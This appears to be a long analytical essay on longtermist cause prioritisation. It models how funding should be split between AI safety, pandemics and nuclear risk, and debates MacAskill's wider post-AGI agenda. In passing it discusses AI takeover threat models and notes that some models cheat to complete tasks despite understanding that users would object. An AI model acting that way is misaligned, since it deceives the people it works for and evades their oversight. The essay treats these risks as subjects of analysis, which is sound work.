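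He also answered people who want to divide their effort among several causes. He accepted that this makes sense when causes are comparable or when extra money and people do less and less good, but he thought AI's advantage was big enough to remain despite diminishing returns. On personal fit, he argued that AI needs such a wide range of skills that even most longtermist biologists should switch to it. His examples of useful work included managing projects, building political influence, making a lot of money and writing realistic fiction about AGI. Defining "AI work" this broadly makes his conclusion easier to accept and less demanding.

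One commenter agreed that most of the future's value depends on how people build AGI, but objected that a nuclear war or a pandemic could kill everyone first. Someone very well suited to nuclear work might therefore reduce total risk more by staying in it. Campos replied that no risk other than AI could literally kill everyone. He thought that about 1,000 survivors might be enough to start again, and he challenged his critics to describe an extinction scenario and multiply out the probabilities. Others answered that this challenge favours risks that are simple to describe, and that describing a pathogen scenario in detail could help an attacker. A commenter taking part in a forecasting tournament put the chance of extinction from biological risks by 2045 substantially above 1 in 10,000.

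Another commenter pointed out that a disaster could ruin the long-run future without killing everyone. A collapse of civilisation with a 90% chance of recovery would count as a tenth of an existential catastrophe. Campos replied that even then, his claim would fail only if the chance of a collapse caused by a biological disaster this century exceeded 5%. A 5% chance of collapse counts as a 0.5% existential risk, a twentieth of the 10% risk that Ord assigns to AI.

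Campos assumed that returns don't diminish for the first few thousand people who work on AI. If that is right, an advantage of 20 to 1 is a reason for all of those people to work on AI. A split of 95 to 5 makes sense only if returns diminish.

### From big stakes to the next dollar

The usual way to compare causes is to multiply three quantities:

- **Scale:** the good done by solving 1% of the problem
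- **Tractability:** the share of the problem that a 1% increase in resources would solve
- **Neglectedness:** the percentage increase in resources that one more dollar brings

The comparison depends only on how much good an extra dollar does, but Campos's argument is almost entirely about scale. A million dollars increases a $10 million field by 10% and a $1 billion field by only 0.1%. If the two problems are equally tractable, the one with the bigger field needs 100 times the scale for an extra dollar to do as much good there.

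A simple model shows how these quantities determine a budget. Suppose that each doubling of spending on a cause does the same amount of good, so the total value is the sum over causes of

w × ln(x)

where x is the spending on a cause and w is a weight that combines its scale and tractability. The next dollar spent on a cause is then worth w/x. If that figure were higher for one cause than another, moving a dollar between them would do some good, so the best budget makes w/x equal everywhere. The best shares are therefore proportional to the weights.

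If AI has 20 times the weight of pandemics, the best funding split is about 95 to 5. If the actual split is 99 to 1, the next dollar is worth about 0.2 (20/99) in AI and 1 in pandemics. An extra dollar then does about five times as much good in pandemic work, although AI is the more important cause.

On these weights, though, giving AI slightly too much does much less harm than giving it far too little. Giving AI 99% of the budget is as bad as losing about 4% of it, while giving AI half is as bad as losing 39%.

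The result depends heavily on how fast returns diminish. The table keeps the weights at 20 to 1.

| When spending on a cause doubles, the next dollar does | Best split, AI to pandemics | Best use of the next dollar at 99 to 1 |
|---|---|---|
| As much good as before | 100 to 0 | AI, by 20 times |
| 71% as much | 99.75 to 0.25 | AI, by 2 times |
| Half as much (the model above) | 95 to 5 | Pandemics, by 5 times |
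| A quarter as much | 82 to 18 | Pandemics, by 490 times |

Returns could also diminish for pandemic work but not for AI. Suppose a funder has split $100 million 95 to 5 between AI and pandemic work, and that each further dollar for AI is worth as much as the last. If she gets another $100 million, all of it should go to AI. If returns to AI instead diminish as in the model, she should split the new money 95 to 5 as well.

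The best weights we have come from the earlier pandemic example, which used Ord's figures and favoured AI by 33 to 1 if transformative AI is 10 years away and by 6.5 to 1 if it is 50 years away. If the same percentage increase in spending removes the same share of either risk, AI should get 97% of the money in the first case and 87% in the second, with the rest going to pandemics. If AI makes pandemics ten times as likely in the next decade, the ratio falls to about 3 to 1 and pandemics should get around a quarter of the money. AI gets most of the money in all three cases, but pandemics get more than Campos's 5% in two of them.

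### Where the money goes

The largest funder in this area is Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, whose money comes mainly from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and Cari Tuna. Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*, from late summer 2026, gives these figures:

| | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI safety | $168 million | $351 million | Over $1 billion expected for the year |
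| Biosecurity | $30 million | $65 million | Over $150 million so far |

The biggest funder gave AI between five and six times as much as biosecurity in 2024 and 2025, and the ratio for 2026 will probably be similar or a little lower. That still gives pandemics a larger share than Ord's figures would justify if AI were 10 years away. Governments and other funders also spend on pandemics, which makes an extra dollar there worth less, but AI may be raising the risk of a pandemic.

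The rough estimates in *AI Safety Funder Bulletin*, a mid-2026 digest, add up to about $550 million for AI safety across the main funders in 2025 and about $1.8 billion expected in 2026. The digest counts some money twice, and funding labeled as AI work can include other causes. For example, the OpenAI Foundation's $250 million for "AI resilience" also covers biosecurity.

Smaller funders have concentrated much more on AI. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, financed by the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, allocated about $34 million in 2025. According to *SFF 2025 funding by cause area*, roughly $29.4 million went to AI and $2.6 million to biosecurity. All other global catastrophic risks together got about $160,000, or about 0.5% of the total. The fund used to give more to reducing nuclear risk and to general disaster preparedness.

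### Has funding for other existential risks fallen?

The largest funder now gives about five times as much to work on pandemics as it did in 2024, so the reader who told Clatterbuck that this funding had fallen dramatically was wrong about pandemics, at least at that funder.

The evidence for the other causes is mixed. *Historical EA funding data* (2025) found that Open Philanthropy's grants for AI had grown, while its grants for other existential risks were about the same as in the previous five years. But the breakdown covers only one funder, and Open Philanthropy's public database may have been missing as much as half of its 2025 spending on catastrophic risks. Commenters also asked why well-known research groups were shrinking if funding was steady.

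One of those groups is ALLFED, the Alliance to Feed the Earth in Disasters, which studies how to feed people after a nuclear winter or a collapse of industry. In November 2025 it reported that most funders had moved to AI since 2024 and that it had halved its team and programmes. It was asking for donations, so it had a reason to stress the funding shortage, but the Survival and Flourishing Fund's figures support its account of that fund. A commenter connected with ALLFED listed several other organisations that had moved almost entirely to AI work.

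Nuclear work has lost funding for reasons besides AI. The MacArthur Foundation, once its biggest private funder, was not longtermist, and by one account it left because of internal politics and changing priorities. A new group of funders is trying to fill part of the gap. Its first round gave $5.44 million to 12 projects out of nearly 500 applications, according to Carnegie Corporation of New York's *Consortium to Reduce Nuclear Dangers Announces First Round of Grant Awards* (2026). Coefficient Giving recently made a single AI safety grant of $160 million, about 29 times as much. Many of the rejected nuclear proposals may have been weak, but it is hard to believe that only 12 were worth funding.

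Small donors are also losing the general funds that let them support a mixture of causes. In August 2026 EA Funds, which manages donations for the effective altruism movement, replaced its Long-Term Future Fund with a Transformative AI Fund that supports biosecurity and nuclear work only where they overlap with AI. The old fund's managers write in *Closing the LTFF* that it had already become mostly about AI, so the change affected the fund's name more than its grants. Giving What We Can reports in *Our plans for the Risks and Resilience Fund* that the other general fund it relied on, run by the adviser Longview Philanthropy, is closing as well.

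Some funding is moving the other way. In 2026, the Survival and Flourishing Fund opened separate rounds for climate change, animal welfare and human enhancement to support causes it had neglected. It planned to give $2–4 million each to climate change and animal welfare.

The reader's claim is therefore roughly right for nuclear war, food supply and general resilience, especially among smaller funders, and wrong for pandemics. On Ord's figures, this pattern may even be sensible, but that depends almost entirely on how much nuclear work also lowers AI risk. Counting only the direct effect, halving nuclear risk over 10 years is worth about a thousandth as much as halving AI risk. The best split of funding between AI and nuclear work would then be around 1,100 to 1, which favors AI more than the Survival and Flourishing Fund's 180 to 1. But if halving nuclear risk also lowered AI risk from 10%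 to 9.9%, the best split would be about 48 to 1, and the next dollar added to the Fund's split would do more good in nuclear work.

Figures on people are harder to find than figures on money. In the 2024 survey of the effective altruism community, about 1,850 people answered questions about causes. They most often called AI risk (35%) and global health (30%) a top priority, while 15% chose biosecurity. Rethink Priorities' *Which cause areas do Effective Altruism community members prioritize?* reports that nuclear security and climate change had fallen to their lowest ratings yet. On average, respondents wanted only about 35% of resources to go to longtermist causes. The survey records what people think others should fund, not where they work, and it predates the latest jump in AI.

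### The new money from AI companies

Anthropic's stock market debut in November 2026 could make all these budgets look small. Pollard (2026) reports in *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* that the company's seven founders have promised to give away 80% of their shares, worth $112 billion at the offer price. The company also plans to put 5% of its shares into a public benefit fund. Many employees will also have money to give, though most can't sell the bulk of their shares until spring.

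Nobody knows how much of this will reach charities. Nan Ransohoff, who works on public goods at the payments company Stripe, estimates that wealth from AI could add at least $37 billion a year to intended giving. Asterisk's *What should we do about all this AI money?* points out that her estimate assumes rich people will give away about 10% of their wealth a year, when they have usually given only 1–1.5%, though the estimate might also be far too low. The founders' pledge would produce about $11 billion a year at 10%, and $1.1–1.7 billion at the usual rate. *'Voluntary, revocable'* (Canelakes, 2026) emphasises that the founders can withdraw the pledge, which is voluntary. Its value also depends on the share price.

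Even the low figure would nearly match everything the main funders expect to spend on AI safety in 2026. Whether the money should then go to AI depends on how fast returns diminish, and there are signs that returns to money in particular are diminishing. EA Funds thinks good organisations are now scarcer than money. Coefficient Giving says that staff time is its main constraint and that there are more promising projects than people to work on them. Still, it roughly doubled its AI giving in 2025, is on course to nearly triple it in 2026, and reports that it keeps finding grants it is excited about. But funders tend to find their own grants promising, and the results will take years to judge.

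If organisations can't absorb much more, some of the new money should go to causes that can use it. Coefficient Giving is already doing this. It raised its 2026 commitment to charities recommended by GiveWell, which looks for the most cost-effective ways to help the world's poorest people, from $175 million to $1 billion, partly because it expects other donors to arrive. A larger total budget makes AI work less likely to crowd out everything else, provided funders don't fix the total for each category.

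Donations also depend on AI companies' share prices, which will probably fall if AI progress stalls. At the same time, slow projects on nuclear arms or institutions would become more valuable, because transformative AI would be further away. A donor can insure against a stall by selling some AI shares early and committing the proceeds to those projects for several years.

### Hedging across worldviews

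Uncertainty about the weights, often given as a reason to spread money around, doesn't always lead to a more even split. Suppose a funder thinks it equally likely that AI work has 39 times the weight of pandemic work or that the two have equal weight. If she is unsure how much good AI work does, its average weight is 20 and she should split her money 95 to 5, as before. If she is instead unsure how much good pandemic work does, its average weight is about half that of AI work, and the best split is 66 to 34.

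She may be unable to average the two possibilities, because they rest on different moral views with no common unit. She could then divide the money in half and spend one half as each view recommends, which gives 74 to 26. This approach, called worldview diversification, helps explain why Coefficient Giving supports AI safety, chicken welfare and malaria prevention. In the funder's newsletter, Klemin lists it among the concepts "essential to our grantmaking".

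This kind of hedging protects better against being wrong about ethics than against being wrong about AI. A longtermist who is sure that future people matter and doubts only the date of transformative AI has less reason to fund malaria nets and more reason to fund slow longtermist work that will be useful if AI arrives late. Giving What We Can also keeps its general fund broad, because its donors disagree about how to reduce catastrophic risk.

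### Who should switch?

Personal fit can reverse the ranking of causes for an individual. If the average recruit does five times as much good in AI as in pandemics, an epidemiologist who is ten times as effective as that recruit in pandemics, but only average in AI, should stay in her own field.

Campos is right that AI work needs many kinds of skill, but that shows only that the epidemiologist could find something to do in it. She would probably be an average project manager for an alignment team, a job someone else could do almost as well, while very few people could do her present job.

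Comparative advantage also matters when people coordinate. Suppose two people must fill one AI job and one biosecurity job. Ana would do 10 units of good in AI and 9 in biosecurity, and Ben would do 6 in AI and 1 in biosecurity. Choosing alone, Ana would take the AI job because she does more good there. But the pair do 15 units of good if she takes the biosecurity job and only 11 if she takes the AI job. A community repeats this mistake when its members each pick the top-ranked cause separately.

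*Updates on the EA catastrophic risk landscape*, which summarises conversations with senior people in the field in early 2024, attributes the growth in AI safety by then partly to newcomers and partly to people leaving other work. Growth from newcomers leaves the other fields intact, so it sacrifices much less than growth from people switching.

### What it costs to let a field lapse

ALLFED asked for about $400,000, on top of what it expected from large funders, to keep its core team and main projects going for a year. That is about 0.04% of what Coefficient Giving expects to commit to AI safety in 2026. Small sums can therefore preserve expertise that would be slow to rebuild. Founders Pledge, which advises entrepreneurs on giving, makes a similar case for its grants on nuclear and biological risks.

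A low cost alone doesn't make a project worth funding. ALLFED estimates that its work may improve the long-run future more per dollar than AI safety does, but it is judging its own work, and the result depends on how often a starving civilisation would fail to recover. The allocation model also exaggerates the case for small fields. It implies that the first dollar spent on any cause is almost infinitely valuable, whereas a field with two part-time researchers may achieve nothing. Funders should either pay for a team large enough to be useful or stop funding the field, rather than spread small sums over every neglected problem.

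### When AI work does harm

The model assumes that money spent on AI safety makes the world safer, but some of it may speed up AI instead, as Clatterbuck and her colleagues warned. Suppose a project has a 40% chance of doing as much harm as it would otherwise do good. Its expected value is then a fifth of the original estimate (0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2). A weight of 20 falls to 4, and the best split between AI and pandemics moves from 95/5 to 80/20.

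"AI work" can include efforts that oppose each other. Campos advised people who aren't worried about misaligned AI to work on putting good governance around AGI and then to make it arrive as soon as possible. Two longtermists could both follow his advice, one trying to hasten AGI and the other trying to delay it, and their efforts would partly cancel out.

The chance of harm differs greatly between AI projects, so it is a stronger argument for choosing carefully among them than for leaving the field. Coefficient Giving is trying to persuade staff at the leading AI companies to found safety organisations, which would take skilled people away from building more capable systems, though the companies can hire replacements. Work on air filters or early detection of pathogens has almost no chance of speeding up AI. That is an advantage for a funder who thinks AI is coming too fast and can't tell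 which safety projects would speed it up.

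## Does widening the AI agenda weaken work on alignment?

Longtermists who put AI first still have to decide what counts as AI work. If AI subsumes the other causes, then power grabs, persuasion, digital minds and claims on space all count, and people who might have worked on alignment have many more problems to choose from. Whether they should work on those problems instead depends on how likely an AI takeover is and how badly the future could turn out without one.

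### MacAskill's longer list

In his October 2025 memo, MacAskill said effective altruism should take on the whole task of making the transition to a world with AGI go well. He rejected the view that the movement spotted AI early, has done its job and can fade away, and the view that it should go back to global health, animal welfare and giving.

He counted five causes on the movement's current list: global health, factory farming, AI safety, biosecurity and "meta" work, such as building the movement itself. His illustrative new list has 16. The eleven additions fall roughly into four groups:

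| Concern | Causes MacAskill added |
|---|---|
| How AI systems should behave and what people owe them | AI character; AI welfare; economic and political rights for AI systems |
| What AI does to people's thinking | Persuasion and the spread of false beliefs; AI that helps people reason, decide and coordinate |
| Who holds power | AI-enabled coups; preserving democracy; people gradually losing control to AI |
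| The very long run | Space governance; risks of suffering on an astronomical scale; research on which long-run problems matter most |

He also suggested that at least 30% of what the movement teaches should cover causes other than AI safety, biosecurity, animal welfare and global health, and that about half of its online debate should be about the transition. He proposed that perhaps 15% of its people should work mainly on the new causes for now, rising to 30% or more, and that at least half should see them as causes they might move to within a few years.

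MacAskill thinks an extra person working on the new causes generally does more good than an extra person in technical safety research or safety policy. He argues that the new causes together matter at least as much as alignment and biosecurity, and that hardly anyone works on them. Fellowships steadily train alignment researchers, and some employers pay new ones around $1 million a year, including shares. Someone who campaigns publicly on the new causes earns far less and gets more abuse.

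He conceded that his main arguments might seem very weak to anyone who thinks AI takeover is very likely, because reducing that risk would then be essentially all that matters. He added that some people with much higher estimates of that risk than his agreed with him to varying degrees, but he didn't name them.

### Chance times quality

MacAskill's S × F model shows when the concession applies. If takeover is the only catastrophe and a future after one is worth nothing, then

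value = s × q

where s is the chance of avoiding a takeover and q is the quality of the future without one, as a fraction of the best achievable. Raising s by one percentage point adds q points of value, and raising q by one point adds s points. At s = 0.9 and q = 0.3, a point on q is worth three times as much as a point on s. At s = 0.2 the order reverses, and a point on s is worth one and a half times as much.

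A one-point improvement may be much harder to achieve on one side than the other, so the table also shows the gain from halving each problem. The table keeps q at 0.3 throughout.

| Chance of avoiding takeover | One point on s | One point on q | Halving takeover risk | Halving the shortfall in quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.9 | 1.5 | 31.5 |
| 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 7.5 | 17.5 |
| 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 10.5 | 10.5 |
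| 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 12 | 7 |

On either measure, the better target is whichever of s and q is smaller. The model also gives the increase in q needed to make up for moving some researchers out of alignment. If the move lowers s by one point, they have to raise q by a third of a point when s = 0.9, but by one and a half points when s = 0.2.

MacAskill's *Better Futures* essays assume a high s and a low q. Forethought's *The Basic Case for Better Futures* (2025) illustrates this with 80% for survival and 10% for quality. At those figures, cutting the shortfall in quality by 1% is worth 36 times as much as cutting existential risk by 1%. In *Better Futures*, MacAskill says figures like these are close to his own views. He told one critic that his argument needs only an existential risk below 90%, the point at which s falls to 10% and equals q. He admitted that the argument "gets a lot weaker"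 as the risk rises.

Where the next researcher should go depends on how neglected and how hard each problem is, as well as on the stakes. Forethought guesses that the shortfall in quality is about 100 times as big a problem as the risk of not surviving, 10 to 100 times more neglected, and 10 to 100 times harder to make progress on. Taken literally, these guesses make work on quality at least 10 times as valuable as work on survival. Forethought claims only that the two are at least roughly comparable in value, which seems wise given how rough the guesses are. It also says that if the case for working on quality fails, it is probably because the work is too hard.

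The low figure for q is at least as disputable as the figure for s. Rafael Ruiz, in the discussion under Hutchinson's post, distinguished "easygoing" from "fussy" views of utopia. On an easygoing view, a world of free and happy people already has most of the value possible, so q might be 0.9. Someone who holds that view and puts the chance of takeover at 20% should work on preventing takeover, even though they and MacAskill estimate about the same risk.

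### Does everything else depend on alignment?

The strictest critics say that no other problem is worth solving unless people solve alignment. RobertM, who works at Lightcone, which runs the forum LessWrong, made a subtler version of this argument in a comment on MacAskill's memo. RobertM thinks takeover is more likely than MacAskill does, but said this wasn't their main disagreement. RobertM thinks that once superintelligence exists, people will no longer control what happens, for good or ill, so preserving democracy or shaping AI character would matter mostly as a way to get a friendly superintelligence.

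RobertM saw little chance of a future that loses more than 10% but less than 90% of its potential value. This amounts to putting q at about 0.9 or higher if alignment succeeds, so the view has the same effect in the model as Ruiz's easygoing one. RobertM's reason is different, though, and is that an aligned superintelligence will solve the remaining problems. Much of MacAskill's case rests on the opposite expectation, that an AI can faithfully serve people who use it badly. The commenter calebp also disagreed with RobertM, and thought work on democracy, persuasion and coups was probably more useful at present than additional work on alignment.

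Ord questioned whether even a very high chance of takeover would make the other problems unimportant. Suppose there is a 90% chance that a misaligned AI takes over, and a 90% chance that a world that avoids takeover squanders most of its potential. The chance of a near-best future is then 1%. Completely solving either problem raises it to 10%, but halving both risks raises it to about 30%. The order of the two problems doesn't affect these figures.

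MacAskill agreed, then gave an example that favours alignment more. Suppose AI takeover has a 90% chance of happening and the other problems would remove only half of the future's value. The expected value is then 5% of the best future's value. Eliminating takeover risk raises it to 50%, while halving both problems raises it to 41%. He still preferred working on both, because halving two problems is probably easier than eliminating one.

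The order of work matters too. In MacAskill's case, halving takeover risk alone raises the value from 5% to 27.5%, while halving the other losses alone raises it only to 7.5%. But once takeover risk is down to 45%, halving it again brings the value to about 39%, while halving the other losses brings it to 41%. If every halving takes the same effort, even someone who starts out 90% sure of a takeover should work on alignment first, but do the second halving on the other problems. This conclusion depends heavily on the assumption of equal effort, and nobody knows what it takes to halve takeover risk once.

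### What the product leaves out

Multiplying s by q treats them as independent, but the same conditions may affect both. Forethought imagines that the world is equally likely to be well run or badly run. If it is well run, the risk of catastrophe is 2% and the future is worth 19% of the best one. If it is badly run, the risk is 38% and the future is worth 1%. The future's average quality is 10%. But anyone who prevents a catastrophe has a 95% chance of being in the badly run world, so the future they save is worth only 1.9% on average. This makes survival work about a fifth as valuable as it first appears.

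The numbers are invented, and Forethought acknowledges an argument in the other direction. If people can get a great deal of intelligence out of a given amount of computing, takeover becomes more likely, but a good future could also achieve more.

Low survival odds also make it harder to improve quality. *Focusing on flourishing even when survival is unlikely* points out that if people will probably lose control, the worlds where they don't are strange. Perhaps terrorists destroyed the data centres, or civilisation collapsed before anyone built superintelligence. Those worlds also differ greatly from one another. Moving power from AI companies to governments would help if the world survived because governments were unexpectedly sensible, but it could do harm if the world survived because governments blundered into a nuclear war that stopped AI development. The event that saved the world may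 also have undone earlier reforms. Someone who puts s at 0.05 therefore has more reason to favour alignment than the product suggests.

The model also counts a future after a takeover as worthless. If it is worth r instead, then

value = s × q + (1 − s) × r

and a point on s is worth only q − r. With r at 0.1 and q at 0.3, a point on s is worth 0.2, so at s = 0.2 it exactly ties with a point on q. In that case a point on r is worth 0.8, four times as much as either. Forethought wants developers to choose AI systems' goals partly with this in mind, so that even an AI that escapes human control still produces a decent future. Work on AI character could contribute to this, though we have little idea how to raise r on purpose. An AI that ignores its designers on the matter of taking over might well ignore them about everything else.

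Some work raises both s and q. Bella, a commenter on *Why are longtermists so much less focused on human extinction these days?*, suggested that a dictator who relies on AI to stay in power would make a takeover easier or bring it forward. Hutchinson mentions pausing AI development and protecting whistleblowers at AI companies as measures against both dangers. Such projects may involve no trade-off.

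Finally, q covers several problems. Wei Dai, who started out in cryptography research, suspects that at least one of MacAskill's new causes can't be addressed without pausing AI development for decades. For example, AI welfare may depend on understanding consciousness, and defending people against AI persuasion may depend on philosophical questions that take decades to answer. Dai worries that people who build careers on their own solutions will resist hearing that the solutions are inadequate, making a pause harder to agree on.

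MacAskill favours slowing down, including a pause at roughly human-level AI, but he thinks short delays bring most of the benefit. He thinks going from six months to a year is worth at least as much as going from ten years to twenty, and is far easier. Dai replied that this may not hold if people have to solve several problems and can't fail at any of them. Suppose the chance of failing at a problem starts at 50% and halves every decade. With one problem, the first decade of a pause adds 25 percentage points to the chance of success and the second adds 12.5. If people have to solve four independent problems, the first decade adds 25 points and the second adds 27.

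Michael Dickens concluded from the same exchange that if MacAskill favours a pause at human-level AI, then preparing for one, through international agreements and ways of tracking AI chips, should rank at least as high as the causes on MacAskill's list. The list doesn't include this preparation as a separate cause.

### Has alignment lost people or money?

Widening the agenda can take effort away from alignment only if the same people could do either job, and often they could. A commenter called cb accepted that AI character and digital minds might matter about as much as AI safety, but wouldn't send the next talented person there. In cb's view, the new fields offer few mentors and little feedback, so it is easy to achieve nothing or steer a field in a bad direction, and the wise and careful people who could cope with this are also the ones who do well in alignment and AI policy. Still, cb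 thought it reasonable to consider moving into the new areas in three or four years if better openings appear.

One of MacAskill's arguments strengthens this objection. He reports that people with an effective altruist outlook tend to have far more impact in AI safety than others, because they look for important work that nobody is doing. If so, alignment loses more when one of them moves to space governance than when a typical safety researcher does. He could answer that the same outlook is worth even more where almost nobody works, but he would need evidence about both fields to show this.

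He also admits that the new areas can't absorb many people yet. He expects a few people to build organisations and work out what is worth doing while most follow other careers and wait, much as in AI takeover work around 2014. So for the next few years, his proposal and cb's advice differ mostly on what a small group of researchers and founders should do.

Students are a different case because the typical member of a university group is about 20 and needs around three years before contributing much to alignment. The students MacAskill had in mind would therefore start in 2028 at the earliest, too late to help align superintelligence if it comes before then. Some of the other problems would still need work after superintelligence arrives, and those problems matter more if AI comes later. However, MacAskill considers it a strong counterargument that AI safety groups are growing very fast on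 campuses, often displacing effective altruism groups, and that students who join something else miss that growth.

There is no sign that the wider agenda has left alignment short of money, since Coefficient Giving's AI safety budget has grown so fast. In the discussion of MacAskill's memo, Eli Rose, who runs a grantmaking team at Coefficient Giving, said the team was open to funding more work in the new areas than it got applications for. In May 2026, MacAskill guessed that effective altruists and the AI safety community still put ten to a hundred times as much money and labour, adjusted for quality, into AI safety as into preventing an extreme concentration of human power. Even if his guess is several times too high, the wider agenda is small compared with the work it supposedly threatens.

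These figures don't measure alignment research alone, because "AI safety" budgets also pay for policy work and model testing. They also don't show how many gifted people would have gone into alignment if nobody had offered them an alternative, and a field can grow quickly while losing the few people it most needs.

The attention might also harm the new fields. Raymond D, who works on how people could gradually lose control to AI, wouldn't choose to double the number of people in these areas if all the newcomers judged everything by its consequences, as effective altruists tend to. Such people often frame problems in terms of individuals and their welfare, and could miss how cultures and institutions change. In reply to a related worry from Dai, MacAskill said that effective altruism shouldn't be the only hub for this work, but that almost nobody else was doing it.

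### What "AI safety" now means

MacAskill expects civilisation to outlast an AI takeover, and he sees AI safety as being about who guides the future. Commenting on Hutchinson's post, Lucas Tucker asked whether this makes AI safety more about empowering the right people than about aligning any particular technology, and when one should take priority over the other.

It is reasonable to worry that widening the AI agenda weakens work on alignment. Researchers can at least try to test whether a system is aligned, but they have no comparable test for "empowering the right people." Two groups that each think they are the right people could both call their efforts safety work. A donor who gives to AI safety to prevent a takeover may end up paying for a campaign about elections.

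MacAskill's list is a partial answer, because it keeps AI safety as one cause among 16 and names the others separately. This protects the meaning of "AI safety" better than current practice does. RobertM noted that people already work on many of the supposedly new causes under the heading of AI safety. Since the label was already broad before MacAskill's proposal, funders who care about the distinction would do better to ask whether each project makes a takeover less likely than to rely on the name.

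Separate names don't settle Tucker's question about priorities, however. A perfectly aligned AI would still be a disaster for the future in the hands of someone who wants to rule for ever. But choosing good people to be in charge of an AI achieves very little if nobody can control it.

### Coalitions and the message

Researchers can divide 16 causes among themselves, but a political campaign has to make specific demands. In *Don't Build An AI Safety Movement* (2025), the commentator Anton Leicht opposed plans for a popular movement. He thought arguments about losing control of AI were too complicated to rally a crowd, so members would join out of anger about jobs, the environment or technology companies, and those concerns would take over the movement.

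Fixed demands also hold a movement together, but useful safety policy keeps changing with the technology. A campaign to pause AI at the level of GPT-4, a 2023 model, would be unworkable today. And nobody can observe whether the risk of extinction is falling, so supporters could not tell whether they were winning.

Leicht also feared that organised campaigning would discredit the support that already exists. Ninety-nine US senators voted to strike down a moratorium that would have blocked states from regulating AI. Leicht thinks this happened because the public opposition looked genuine. The moratorium's supporters could have dismissed that opposition if well-funded safety groups had organised it.

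*AI Safety Can't Afford a Second Cause* makes a related argument, that people working on AI safety should stay out of unrelated politics. It accepts that AI safety needs political work such as regulating computing power and negotiating treaties. But it argues that an astronomer who had found an asteroid on course for Earth wouldn't spend her spare time posting about zoning reform, and that if she did, people would start to doubt the asteroid was real. The essay's warning example is climate change, which became a partisan issue despite a universal message and the appeal of polar bears, partly because activists took up other causes.

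One reader worried instead that by keeping its distance from the left, the AI safety community had left its members without a suspicion of commercial motives, and that many of them went to work for the companies racing to build AI. *We are fighting a shared battle* argues similarly that people worried about extinction and people worried about present harms face the same opponents, the AI companies, and need each other's strength. But the two groups may still need different policies. A law on deepfakes, for example, may satisfy people worried about present harms but do nothing to prevent an AI takeover.

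In spring 2026, campaigners answered Leicht in Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies*. Alex McCoy of the advocacy group Humans First said that Congress will legislate on AI regardless, and that whoever has an organised constituency will shape the result. John Sherman, who campaigns on extinction risk, sees jobs, children and data centres as indirect routes to the same goal. In a 2025 poll by Seismic, every demographic group ranked existential risk last among its worries about AI. If the public already ranks the issue last, campaigners have little to lose by making it part of a coalition.

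This is a good answer to the fear that existential risk would lose public attention, but a weaker one to Leicht's worry about credibility. The Center for AI Safety parted with Sherman just over two weeks after hiring him, when clips emerged of him saying that the "proper reaction" to the AI race was to burn down the labs. He said he regretted the wording. An organisation that relies on a reputation for sober expertise can't withstand many episodes like that. Leicht prefers narrow groups that speak for a real constituency on one issue, such as Encode, a youth organisation that backed laws against child sexual abuse material. These groups can support safety measures politically without anyone mistaking them for the whole field.

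The dispute over coalitions has less to do with MacAskill's proposal than it might seem. His list leaves out jobs and data centres, the issues that draw crowds. It includes rights for AI systems and the governance of distant galaxies, which would probably strike the public as odder than extinction. A safety organisation that campaigned for these would lose credibility without gaining many allies, which is a reason to leave those causes to separate organisations. Coups and the defence of democracy are the exception, because many people who have never thought about the far future already care about them.

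### Why longtermists changed their minds

The wider agenda is already attracting longtermists. In February 2026, MacAskill asked people at the Existential Security Summit to rank nine areas for a highly capable person who could work productively on any of them. AI-enabled concentration of human power came first and misaligned power-seeking AI second. AI's effects on reasoning and coordination tied for third with governance after AGI. Biosecurity was fifth, followed by AI character, AI wellbeing and rights, acausal trade (cooperation between parties that can't communicate but can predict each other) and space governance.

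Only 16 people answered, and MacAskill warned that they were probably not typical of the summit. The question was also about where one more person would help most, so someone who thinks alignment matters far more than anything else could still put power concentration first because so few people work on it. Even so, the ranking suggests that some people close to the field no longer think every additional recruit should work on preventing AI takeover.

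Hutchinson examined whether such a shift is justified and found several respectable reasons for it. Current AI systems understand brief, vague requests fairly well, so machines with wholly alien goals now look less likely. More people work on alignment than before, so each additional person probably adds less. AI has advanced fast enough to outrun governments but slowly enough for a few ambitious people to see what is coming and plan to control it. She also considers the US federal government unusually hostile to safety legislation and less respectful of the separation of powers than it used to be.

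Hutchinson also found influences that could have changed people's minds without giving them good reasons. The upheaval on OpenAI's board made the pursuit of power by AI companies vivid, even to people who should have expected it. American politics became more tribal, so defending democracy felt more urgent. Concentration of power is also easier to discuss with allies who don't care about the far future, which gives longtermists a perhaps unconscious incentive to stress it. Hutchinson suspects she has partly been following the general mood without fully understanding the reasons behind it.

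Others in the discussion offered similar explanations. Jordan Arel suggested that those most worried about extinction had stopped calling themselves longtermists, which would make the remaining longtermists look as if they had changed their minds. Tobias Häberli agreed that views had shifted over the past two years, but thought the community had been unusually preoccupied with extinction just before that. If he is right, some of the change is a return to normal.

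Hutchinson's most important reason, that alignment looks more promising, is also the one most open to challenge. A model can understand what people want without being motivated to do it. She mentions models that cheat to complete a task, and a model can do that even when it understands that its user would object. Her evidence therefore counts against the risk that AI never understands human goals, but much less against the risk of takeover by a system that understands them and pursues something else. Christiano's warning about takeover came six months after she wrote.

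Even if Christiano is right, that doesn't by itself refute MacAskill. If q is 0.3, a point on s is worth more than a point on q only when the chance of takeover exceeds 70%. That threshold falls to 10% if q is 0.9.
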